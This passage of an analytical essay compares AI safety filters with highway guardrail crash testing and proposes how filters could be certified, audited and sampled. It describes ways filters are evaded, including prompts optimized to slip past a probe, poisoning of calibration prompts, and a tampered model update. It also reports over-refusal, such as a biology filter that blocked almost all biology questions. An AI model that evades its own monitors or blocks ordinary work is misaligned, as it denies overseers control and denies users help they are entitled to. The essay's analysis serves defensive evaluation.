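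A guard model can answer a request instead of classifying it because developers often make guard models by giving a general chat model extra training in classification. The finished model still works by predicting the next words, and its original training taught it to answer requests. Its input contains both an instruction to classify and a user's request. If the extra training is too weak for an unusual prompt, the most likely next words may be the start of an answer. Young suggests this explanation but didn't test it.

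The problem may be less serious than it sounds. Young's software identified these responses by looking for long, conversational text, and people checked only a sample. Some of the published examples are harmless, such as a description of how a bank verifies payments. The experiment also capped each response at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so a "complete" disinformation article would have to be very short.

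In most products, nobody would see this text. The chatbot's software looks for a verdict in the guard model's output and discards the rest. Some software doesn't let the guard model write freely and reads only the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". Harmful text could reach someone if the product displays the guard model's output as an explanation or passes it to an agent that treats it as instructions.

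A more likely problem is that the software finds no verdict. If it then lets the request through, the filter has failed just when the prompt was unusual. If it blocks the request, it may be blocking a harmless one. Developers can choose between these outcomes only if they have considered the case in advance.

### When a fallback is less safe

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model can also backfire. paddo quotes Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5.1, which found that the version with fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

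In one set of attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through the fallback model. This doesn't prove that Mythos would have resisted those attacks, because the filter had sent the most suspicious requests to the fallback and left Fable with the easier ones. The harm may also be limited, because a weaker model's answer to a dangerous request is usually less useful. But an older model can be easier to trick and still capable enough to do damage, so developers need to test the filter and the fallback together.

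### Does a filter make people careless?

A filter might lead a developer to skip other precautions, or a user to trust an answer because it passed the filter. The release of Fable shows that filters can at least change important decisions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Anthropic now credits Fable's safeguards with making the model available to everyone.

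When a filter misses misuse, the outcome may differ from what would have happened without the filter. If Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable without its filters, any serious misuse that gets past them is partly a result of relying on them, and so are the benefits to millions of legitimate users.

Besides using a filter, Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch. This is some evidence that the filter didn't replace other precautions, though it comes from the company itself. A small business that buys a guard model might behave differently, for example by no longer reading a sample of its chatbot's answers.

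The idea that a filter gives that business false assurance is plausible but conjectural. Researchers could test it by giving similar development teams the same chatbot, telling only some of them that it has a filter, and comparing how many other checks each group runs. A similar experiment with users could show whether the word "filtered" makes them less likely to verify medical advice.

### When does a filter do more harm than good?

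A filter, like a guardrail, is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. In the earlier example, where 1 request in 1,000 was harmful, the filter caught 85 harmful requests out of 100,000 total requests and wrongly blocked about 8,991 harmless ones, or about 106 false blocks for every catch. The filter therefore does net harm if an average false block causes more than about 1/106 of the harm that an average catch prevents.

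In general, the number of false blocks per catch is:

(share of requests that are legitimate × false-block rate) ÷ (share that are harmful × catch rate)

The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Harmful requests | Caught | Falsely blocked | False blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 9% | 106 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 0.5% | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 9% | 300 |
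| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 9% | 10,588 |

The rates in the second row are close to those of the best guard model in Young's study, which caught 82 percent of harmful prompts and blocked 9 percent of legitimate ones. The fourth row uses that model's estimated catch rate on new prompts.

If each false block wastes $5 of someone's time, a filter with 106 false blocks per catch has to prevent about $529 of harm with the average catch to break even, and a filter for rude jokes would prevent far less.

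A filter for biological weapons could easily be worth having. Suppose that one catch in a million prevents a catastrophe costing $10 billion, and that the other catches prevent nothing. The average catch is then worth $10,000, about 19 times the break-even amount. But at 85 catches per 100,000 requests, the service would have to handle more than a billion requests to expect to prevent one catastrophe. An ordinary incident record would probably show thousands of annoyed users and no benefit.

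Filters can cause rare disasters as well as prevent them. Suppose one false block in 10,000 causes $1 million of damage, for instance because a hospital can't stop a cyberattack in time. The average cost of a false block then rises from $5 to about $105, and the average catch has to prevent about $11,100 of harm for the filter to break even. At that level, even the filter that prevents catastrophes does slightly more harm than good. These amounts are invented, but they show that an average based only on common, minor cases can understate the cost of false blocks.

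The calculation also assumes that a blocked person gives up. If 19 out of 20 would-be attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the average catch is worth $500 instead of $10,000, just below the original break-even point of $529. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 15 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried five times would have a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, a fallback answer reduces the harm from each false block, and other defenses may stop an attacker who gets past the filter.

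A filter can also be worthwhile overall but too strict. In the made-up example with two thresholds, the stricter setting averaged about 2 false blocks per catch, but the 20 catches it added over the looser setting came with 150 more false blocks, or 7.5 each. A developer choosing a threshold should ask whether the extra catches are worth that many false blocks.

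## How far does the comparison with road barriers hold?

A lesson from guardrails applies to AI filters only if the same argument works for both. The argument is this:

1. A finite test covers only part of the conditions in which people use a device.
2. Designers tune the device to the test.
3. The device acts on people and can injure them.
4. The tests don't measure all of these injuries.
5. Therefore, a pass doesn't show that the device does more good than harm in use.

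Tests cover only some conditions, which leaves some doubt about any tested device. Tuning a device to the test adds to the doubt, because the device probably works better in the tested conditions than outside them. Even in the tested conditions, injuries that the test doesn't measure could outweigh the device's benefit. These doubts don't imply that a device that passed is harmful, or that an untested one would be better.

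### Do the premises hold for both?

Tests of both devices leave out some of the conditions they meet in use, but road engineers can estimate how much their tests cover. Data on the speeds, angles and weights in real crashes make it possible to calculate that roughly 60 to 85 percent of crashes fall within the MASH limits. Nobody can calculate what share of meaningful prompts a filter benchmark covers. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the rest.

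For road barriers, the Transportation Pooled Fund's warning about thin safety margins is good evidence that designs are tuned to the test. For filters, the evidence mostly shows an incentive to tune. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes benchmarks as fixed test sets that researchers reuse, often with leaderboards that encourage competition for the top score. Tuning would explain Qwen3Guard's sharp drop in performance on new prompts, but the drop could also have occurred because those prompts were harder.

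Tuning a device to its test is potentially worse for a filter than for a barrier terminal. A terminal tuned to stop a pickup at 62 mph does stop one at that speed, and a crash at 60 mph is much the same. A filter that has memorized test prompts may have learned nothing about any others. But AI testers can keep their prompts secret, while every terminal designer can read the test matrix. MLCommons, an industry consortium, kept the prompts secret for AILuminate, a benchmark of chatbots' answers to more than 24,000 prompts. According to AIwire (2024), none of the tested models had been exposed to them beforehand.

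Both devices act on people, though a filter does so more often and usually with less harm. A driver hits a barrier terminal only after leaving the road, while a filter can check every request from every user. Most false blocks delay the user by a few minutes. Only rare cases, like that of the father who lost his Google account and faced a police inquiry, can be called injuries, so this premise is weaker for filters.

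Crash tests have criteria for harm caused by the barrier itself, and some filter tests likewise count false blocks. *TRACE* (2026), for example, compares the rates of misses and false blocks for 18 guard models. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 had much higher rates of false blocks than of misses.

Counting errors doesn't show how bad each one is. A crash-test lab calculates how fast an occupant would hit the dashboard, but a false-block rate gives the same weight to a blocked joke and a blocked question about an overdose. Pham and colleagues recommend that future work also evaluate the harm that automated safety decisions cause downstream.

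Crash tests also track where the vehicle goes after it hits the terminal, while most filter tests end once the filter has allowed or blocked an action. Ray proves that such tests can miss whether a filter protects people. Two agents might behave identically when nothing blocks them and have filters with the same error rates, but after a block, one stops and the other tries a different forbidden action. No amount of data from labelled examples and unfiltered runs can distinguish these agents, even though the filter protects people only from the one that stops.

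The argument works for both crash barriers and AI filters. For filters, it is strongest on how little anyone knows about the untested inputs and weakest on the severity of the typical injury.

### Cheap tests, full logs and quick repairs

If a device fails once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials drawn from real conditions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Crash-testing a terminal that many times, at $55,000 per crash, would cost $165 million. A filter developer can run 3,000 prompts in a morning, and a million if necessary. This is an advantage, but the prompts have to resemble real ones, because a million questions in the style of an old benchmark may reveal less than 3,000 from recent users.

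Operators can also record every decision their filter makes. Road researchers would love to have such a log.

A log records that the filter blocked a request, but not whether it should have, and rarely what happened next. If someone asks about chest pain, gets a refusal and closes the window, the log records the block but nothing about the person's health. On roads, by contrast, minor scrapes go unrecorded, but a serious injury usually leaves a police report, a hospital record and a wrecked barrier terminal.

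Outsiders can also examine the wreckage after a barrier fails. Harman built his case against the ET-Plus by driving around the country and collecting crushed guardrail heads from the roadside. A critic of an AI filter can't gather evidence this way, because the logs belong to the operator and contain private conversations. Even the operator may not be free to read them, which is why Faulkner and colleagues wanted software to check a filter's decisions.

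Users may not know that a filter has acted, especially if the system weakens an answer instead of refusing. Social media has a similar problem with shadow banning, in which a platform makes posts harder to find without telling their author. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), such measures often escape public scrutiny and procedural challenge.

Outsiders can test a public chatbot much more easily than Harman could test barriers by crashing cars into them. Anyone with an account can send the chatbot a few hundred harmless questions and count the refusals. This can reveal false blocks on the questions the tester thinks of, but not how often real users run into false blocks.

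Filters are also faster to repair than barriers. Turned-down ends were still on Wisconsin's roads more than 40 years after tests showed that they could launch cars. A filter's operator can undo an update or change a threshold within hours. Building a better filter takes longer. Anthropic needed about two months to make Fable 5's biology filter more precise. But a developer who has published a guard model for download can't recall the copies.

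Test results for AI also go out of date because the models change quickly. CNN's Duffy, in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, notes that AI models can gain new capabilities, and so potentially new risks, every week or month. A steel terminal stays the same as the one tested in the lab unless someone hits it or fits the wrong bracket.

### Attackers and unlimited inputs

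Drivers don't aim for a terminal's weak spot, so a terminal that fails in 1 percent of likely crashes will fail in about 1 percent of actual ones. A filter that misses 1 percent of harmful requests can fail far more often, because a person who finds a wording that works can reuse it and post it online. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe that was good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts optimized to evade it.

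Improving the filter doesn't remove this problem. Pham and colleagues warn that adversaries can use a stronger guard model to study the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, and then develop better ways around it.

Physics also limits the crashes a terminal can face, including how fast a pickup can hit it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to treating AI benchmarks like crash tests. They argue that a vehicle that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know which factors determine the result. Nobody has a similar theory for language models, so passing a test on one prompt doesn't guarantee passing on another.

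In one study, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark and wrote 20 versions of each, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning. Eleven language models produced 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by 20.

A 5-point range is weak evidence, since it amounts to eight requests out of 160 and is the gap between the best and worst of 20 versions, but a 20-point range is harder to dismiss. The experiment measured the models' own refusals rather than separate filters, though Young found a similar spread when changing the instructions given to ShieldGemma.

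Stanovsky and colleagues overstate the contrast with roads, though it is real. Slow crashes are the harder test for most sign supports, and the Tesla that slid under a guardrail in Nebraska was within the tested range. Physics didn't guarantee those results in advance, but engineers could use it afterwards to draw up a short list of possible causes, such as the car's low nose and missing engine, which they can measure and test. There may be no such list when a filter blocks one version of a sentence and passes another.

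### One filter in many products

Any flaw in the X-Lite's design was in every X-Lite on the road, just as any flaw in a guard model is in every product that uses it. But cars hit X-Lites one at a time over several years, while a trick that works on one of a hundred products sharing a guard model may work on the other 99 the same afternoon.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the organizations make the same mistakes. The usual worry is that if every employer uses the same hiring software, a person it wrongly rejects may not get a job anywhere.

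Raghavan has since defended monoculture against this objection. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one stays the same however many algorithms employers use. When the top candidate takes the first job, the runner-up gets the next.

That reply doesn't help a blocked user. Hedden and Raghavan grant that the result changes if employers hire everyone whose score passes a fixed threshold, since a variety of algorithms then gives each applicant more chances. They consider this unrealistic for jobs, because using more algorithms would then create more jobs. But most filters do use a fixed threshold. A chatbot has no quota of answers, so blocking one user doesn't free up an answer for another.

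Variety gives attackers more chances too. Suppose three services each block 9 percent of legitimate requests and miss 15 percent of harmful ones:

| Outcome | Same filter in all three | Three independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| All three block a given legitimate request | 9% | 0.07% |
| A given harmful request gets past at least one | 15% | 39% |
| A given harmful request gets past all three | 15% | 0.3% |

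A shared filter is much worse than separate filters for an honest user who tries another service after a block. It is better against someone who needs a recipe for poison and doesn't care which chatbot provides it. It is worse when an attacker wants to hit many targets at once, for example by planting an instruction on a web page that several companies' agents will read. On average, the instruction gets past the same number of agents with shared or separate filters, but with a shared filter it gets past all of them or none.

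Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination, because its rankings directly determine the outcomes. The same is probably true of filters. Researchers can concentrate on one guard model, and the developer can fix it for every customer who accepts the update.

The middle column of the table is realistic, but the right-hand column probably isn't, because different filters may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 general language models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, versus 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after accounting for which company made them.

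Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75 percent would get none. Using a variety of models therefore helped a lot, but much less than independent rankings would have. Some of the 20 percent may have been unsuitable, however, and 20 perfect judges would also have passed over the same people.

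Developers build guard models from language models like these, so guard models may well make some of the same errors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that a filter may also have the same blind spots as the model it monitors, because the two can share training data.

How much of this agreement is suspicious depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of monoculture could virtually disappear when the analyst made different choices, such as what to assume about independent models. Even models with nothing in common will tend to pick the same wrong answer if it is much more plausible than the others.

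Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around the same model. Pairs of safeguards often failed on the same harmful requests, but two separate runs of an attack on the model with no safeguards, used as a baseline, also often succeeded on the same requests. No pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than those two runs did. Much of the overlap seems to exist because some requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without a safeguard.

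The full stack also refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 percent predicted from tests of the individual safeguards. Highway engineers face a similar risk with terminals built from parts that passed testing in different systems.

### Crash tests as a model for AI

People in AI have used the comparison for years, usually as something to aim for. In *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons*, Sinha and Croak (2023) cited the five-star safety rating for cars as an example of the agreed measurement that AI safety lacked. When MLCommons released AILuminate a year later, its president, Peter Mattson, argued that AI models need industry-standard testing as cars and planes do.

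In May 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute modeled on independent crash-test ratings. "We're crash-testing AI," it writes on its website. The institute plans to test the AI products that children use most and publish the results. Duffy reports that it has an annual budget of $20 million. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, but says they have no control over what it publishes.

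These comparisons are with car tests, which have the independent checks that guardrail tests lack. A filter developer who runs a public benchmark in-house and announces the score has even less outside supervision than a guardrail manufacturer. So calling an AI product "crash-tested" could be accurate but less reassuring than most people would assume.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to comparisons like these on political grounds. They argue that in other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and tests then check whether products meet it. In AI, the tests come first and take the standard's place, so companies that write their own tests can gain the authority of an agreed standard without that process having taken place.

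Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that testing was much less developed for AI than for airplanes and automobiles, and called for more research on measurement. They read this as a way to delay regulation and keep the industry's experts at the center of it. His testimony can also be read more kindly, because the remark about testing was true and he wanted the research so that rigorous standards would be meaningful.

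Their general point is still good, although the roadside system isn't a pure example of the alternative, because the institute that designed the ET-2000 also led the team that drafted Report 350. But Report 350 did set a fixed list of tests that a manufacturer couldn't swap for easier ones.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats clinical trials and aviation as useful but imperfect models for evaluating AI, partly because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a filter should have blocked a request, whereas everyone agrees that a broken leg is a bad result.

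### What would a minimum standard excuse?

Lindsay defended the X-Lite by saying that no terminal can protect people in every crash. That is true, and it supports a reasonable case for the roadside system as a whole. If the manual required such a terminal, states would have nothing to install, and drivers would hit bare rail ends or the trees behind them. A test instead sets a minimum standard that keeps out the worst designs at a price states can afford. There is some evidence from real crashes that this works.

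The same defence should excuse some failures of AI filters. No filter can stop every attack, and a developer who has tested against the known ones isn't negligent just because somebody invents another. A filter that blocks most requests for nerve gas recipes is worth keeping even if it misses a few.

The comparison shouldn't excuse false blocks on ordinary requests. A question about a blood test is closer to a family car hitting a barrier at the speed limit on a dry road than to a freak event like a truck hitting a terminal at 90 mph. A device that fails in those conditions doesn't meet any sensible minimum standard.

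Cost is also a weaker excuse for delaying repairs in AI. A highway department can reasonably leave an old terminal in place for a while if replacing it takes a crew and thousands of dollars. A company that knows its filter's threshold is wrong can't use that excuse for leaving it alone for a year, because correcting it only requires changing a setting. Retraining a filter costs more, so how much delay is excusable depends on the repair.

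The defence also assumes that there is a minimum standard. Report 350 set one for every manufacturer, but a filter developer can choose among dozens of benchmarks and publish only the results that make the filter look good.

Even an agreed minimum standard would protect people less from attackers than from accidents. A guardrail terminal that can handle 85 percent of crashes will help in about that share of them, because drivers don't choose how they crash. A determined attacker will look for the 15 percent of cases that a comparable filter misses. But many people who misuse a chatbot aren't determined, and a filter that stops someone who asks once and gives up is still useful.

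## What would a better certification of AI filters require?

A minimum standard for AI filters requires a test that a filter can fail and a body with the authority to reject filters that fail it. In late 2026, many tests exist and lawmakers have begun to require outside audits, but auditors don't have to use those tests.

### What exists in late 2026

Benchmarks measure a filter's errors directly, and some count false blocks. But developers choose which ones to run, and they don't have to reach a particular score. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark with secret prompts, scores a chatbot's answers, so it measures a filter only if the tested chatbot has one.

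Developers also publish reports on their models, often called system cards. California now requires some of this information, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. Every developer of a frontier model must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Neither list includes how often a filter misses harmful content or blocks harmless content.

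The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It therefore covers a filter for weapons requests as a safeguard against such a risk, but mostly doesn't cover filters for suicide methods or harassment.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and imposes similar duties. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but the final law doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

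Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* names the yearly independent audit as a notable difference from the other two laws. In the version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework for handling catastrophic risk and followed it, but the company writes the framework, much as if a guardrail manufacturer could write its own test matrix. The company could promise that a filter will catch 95 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, which an auditor can check, or it could promise only "appropriate safeguards", which gives the auditor no number to check.

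The White House Accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers as internal controls, a team inside the company that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

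Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the question for the auditor, which is whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This probably covers filters, but a filter that blocks too much may be operating as intended. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that its first biology filter blocked almost all biology questions.

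| Measure | Outside check | Does it reach the filter? | False blocks | Performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | As a safeguard against catastrophic risk | No | Reports of critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | As a safeguard against catastrophic risk | No | Reports of critical incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Through the company's own framework | No | Reports of critical incidents, plus the audit |
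| White House Accord | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Probably, as one of the controls | No mention | Yes, judged against the company's intentions |

Critical incidents mostly involve deaths, injuries or a model escaping control, so a company could wrongly block every question about overdoses for a month without having to report it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws because they generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. These disclosures might mention a filter, but they aren't tests with a passing threshold.

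The three state laws also apply only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a guard model with 8 billion parameters would have to be trained on about two quadrillion tokens to reach that threshold. A company that sells a small guard model to schools is therefore outside all three laws, unless it also builds frontier models.

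### Publish the tested range and hide the questions

Crash-test manuals list the test speeds, angles and vehicles, so any state could find out that the X-Lite had passed at about 62 mph. A label on the product might have led officials to ask sooner how the terminal would perform at 70 mph, but the label wouldn't have made it any safer.

A filter's label could list the languages, kinds of harm, input formats and policies tested, along with the threshold and the number of errors in each group. Llama Guard's label would have shown results for harmful content and a blank for instructions hidden in an email. Ray found that the filter caught only about half of those instructions. Making the label would take almost no extra work because the developer already has the information.

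A list of gaps would help attackers a little, which is the main objection to it, but anyone with an account can find out whether a chatbot's filter works in Welsh by writing to it in Welsh. A bigger problem is that the label can't show which untested prompts a pass also applies to, because nobody knows which ones are "close" to the tested prompts.

The federal government has so far kept its own list private, so a buyer can't look up what its tests cover. It finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

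The individual test questions are different, because a developer who has them can train on them. For terminals, labs could add one randomly chosen crash test, which costs about $55,000. A test in which the terminal struck a sedan's front corner, for example, might have revealed the kinking rails that the 2015 task force saw on real roads.

For filters, an outside body could write the prompts, run the filter and return only the totals. It would also have to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a filter to a test with 500 harmful prompts, and each version's true catch rate is 90 percent. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 92.5 percent by luck. Replacing the prompts regularly prevents developers from learning the test this way, but it takes a lot of work. If two people each spend two minutes on a prompt, labelling 5,000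 prompts takes about 330 hours.

Keeping prompts secret also hides the tester's mistakes. Young's new prompts included a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a filter lost a point for allowing it. If that prompt had been secret, nobody outside could have objected. The tester could publish prompts when it retires them so that critics can find bad labels, but only after developers had received their scores.

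### Two limits instead of one score

Crash tests judge damage to the driver's footwell separately from how smoothly the car stops, so a terminal can't make up for failing one by doing well on the other. The limit on how far a door may move inward was vague, and people argued about the last ET-Plus retest as a result. A fixed number would have settled much of that dispute, whether the terminal passed or failed.

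A filter can miss fewer harmful requests by blocking more legitimate ones and still get the same F1 score. On a test with equal numbers of each, a filter that misses 30 percent of harmful requests and blocks no legitimate ones scores 0.82, and so does a filter that catches every harmful request but blocks 43 percent of legitimate ones. The first might suit a general chatbot, but the second would make one nearly unusable.

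To be certified, a filter should have to meet two limits, one for misses and one for false blocks. The limits could be stricter where an error does more damage, such as when a false flag leads to a police report. They could also apply to the dialect or language with the worst results instead of to the average.

These requirements add little to the cost of testing, since the tester has to count both kinds of error anyway. It's harder to choose the numbers. Faulkner and colleagues ran three guard models on 13 datasets, many of them full of attacks, and found these average rates:

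| Guard model | Harmful inputs missed | Legitimate inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 49% | 6% |

If the limits were 10 percent for misses and 1 percent for false blocks, all three models would fail both. Limits loose enough for all three to pass would allow a filter to miss 59 percent of these harmful inputs. Report 350 made a compromise of this kind by setting its criteria partly by what was possible. A similar compromise for filters would be defensible if the limits tightened over time, and if a children's app and a computer-security company could choose different grades of certificate.

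### Retest after every change

Trinity's 4-inch guide channels went on sale without a new pickup test. If the rule for modified devices in FHWA (2015) had applied in 2005, the narrower head would have needed a full set of tests before anyone installed it. It might well have passed, as it did in the retests, but the public would have known about the change.

The rule also discourages small improvements. At $55,000 each, seven crash tests cost $385,000. Narrowing the channels was supposed to save $50,000 a year, so the tests would have used up almost eight years of savings.

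Retesting a filter is much cheaper than retesting a crash barrier, and there are more changes to test for. A new threshold, a new policy or a new version of the underlying model can each change the filter's errors even when its code stays the same. Shire and Kim found that training meant to make a model safer shifted the false-block rate of the attached probe more than ordinary training did. A developer might easily assume the opposite and skip the test.

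Shire and Kim's quick repair, resetting the threshold on stored legitimate prompts, also needs protection from tampering. Suppose the developer has 1,000 stored prompts and sets the threshold so that ten of them score above it. If an attacker slips in ten very harmful prompts, those become the ten that score highest, and the threshold rises until the filter catches only requests that score about as high. The false-block rate would look excellent, but in Shire and Kim's experiments, poisoning 1 percent of the stored prompts left the filter catching at most 1.7 percent of harmful prompts.

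They also simulated an attacker who controls the model update and wants to weaken detection of one kind of harm. For one of the three kinds they targeted, the attack worked in three of five runs without triggering either automatic check. A check using labelled harmful prompts of every kind detected it. So a retest needs harmful prompts as well as legitimate ones, with separate results for each kind of harm.

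Developers may object that a retest delays urgent repairs. An exception for emergencies seems reasonable, provided the developer runs the full test within a few days and publishes the result. Without that deadline, companies could avoid the test by calling most updates emergencies.

### Test the filter where it runs

The 2015 task force found terminals with the wrong brackets, terminals installed on curves, and foundation tubes sticking out of the ground. An inspector with a checklist could catch these faults, which no laboratory test could have revealed.

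Filters have installation faults too. A company might check only the first part of a long conversation, word the instructions badly, or let a request through whenever the guard model returns no verdict. To find these faults, someone has to send test requests through the finished product, including any fallback model that answers after a block.

A total failure is easy to detect. If a filter normally catches 85 percent of a set of harmful prompts, and its errors are independent, it will miss ten in a row about once in 170 million tries. Ten misses therefore almost certainly mean that somebody has disconnected it. Detecting smaller faults takes hundreds of prompts.

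The test requires few resources, but it isn't obvious who should run it. The developer of a downloadable guard model may not know who its customers are, and a small customer may not know what to test. The test account also needs to be exempt from closure for sending harmful requests, but the filter must treat it like any other account. The developer could reasonably supply a test kit, and the customer could run it and keep the results.

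### Who gives the verdict

An independent judge matters most in borderline cases, such as the crash test in which a post cut holes in the car's floor. The outside verification that GAO recommended might not have changed any particular terminal's result, but it would have made the disputed passes easier to believe.

On paper, Illinois has stricter rules for AI auditors than the roadside system has for its labs, which may test their own colleagues' products. The General Assembly barred an AI company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and barred payments that depend on the audit's result.

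The AI company chooses its auditor and can choose another one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. The state could instead assign auditors by lot and pay them from a common fund. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of the office that oversees them, and a state could fund audits the same way.

The main objection is that there aren't enough qualified auditors. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to let the industry grow. The signers of the White House Accord gave themselves four weeks to hire their auditors. Both timelines could be right, since hiring an auditor is much quicker than completing a competent audit. If auditors are scarce, it makes sense to start with the filters whose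 failure could do the most damage.

### Reading a sample of real traffic

Even a good test goes out of date, so someone has to check what the filter does in use. For guardrail terminals, this means recording the crashes people drove away from as well as the fatal ones. Such records would have helped show whether the ET-Plus was more dangerous than its rivals. For a filter, it means reading separate random samples of blocked and allowed requests and grading how serious each error was.

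A filter's blocks are easier to check than what it lets through. By reviewing 500 randomly chosen blocks, reviewers can estimate the share that were mistakes to within about four percentage points. They can't see how the mistakes affected users, so the service would also have to ask some of the blocked users what they did next.

Misses take longer to find. Suppose a certificate requires that no more than 1 in 10,000 allowed requests is harmful. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that *n* randomly chosen requests contain no harmful ones is 0.9999ⁿ. Reviewers want this chance to be at most 5 percent:

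n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

If reviewers read about 30,000 allowed requests and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 allowed requests are harmful. At 30 seconds per request, this takes one person 250 hours, or about six weeks. If reviewers overlook a fifth of harmful requests, they need to read about 37,400 for the same confidence.

A good filter can fail a test that requires zero misses. If only 1 in 100,000 allowed requests is harmful, ten times better than required, a sample of 30,000 will still contain at least one harmful request about a quarter of the time. Allowing up to two misses requires a sample of about 63,000 for the same confidence, but this filter would then wrongly fail less than 3 percent of the time.

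Meeting the limit also doesn't prove that the filter works. If only 1 in 20,000 requests to a service is harmful, the service meets the limit without a filter. To find out what share of harmful requests the filter catches, reviewers have to compare how many it blocked with how many it allowed, so they need a sample of each.

Stratified sampling gets more out of the same reading time. The reviewers divide the allowed requests into groups and read a larger share of the groups where they expect misses. Suppose a service allows a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Of these, 80 are among the 20,000 requests that scored just below the threshold, and 20 are among the other 980,000:

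| How reviewers choose 30,000 requests | Misses they expect to find | Typical error in the estimated total of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all allowed requests | 3 | 57 |
| 10,000 from just below the threshold, 20,000 from the rest | 40.4 | 32 |

To get the typical error down to 32 with a simple random sample, they would have to read about 88,000 requests. They must weight each group by its true size when they calculate the total, or the service will look far worse than it is.

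Reviewers should read more than the near misses, because a filter gives a low score to attacks it doesn't recognize at all, so the worst failures may be among the 980,000. Even with stratifying, reviewers need to read many of those. If they find nothing harmful in 20,000 of them, they can conclude only that the rate of harmful ones in that group is below about 1.5 in 10,000.

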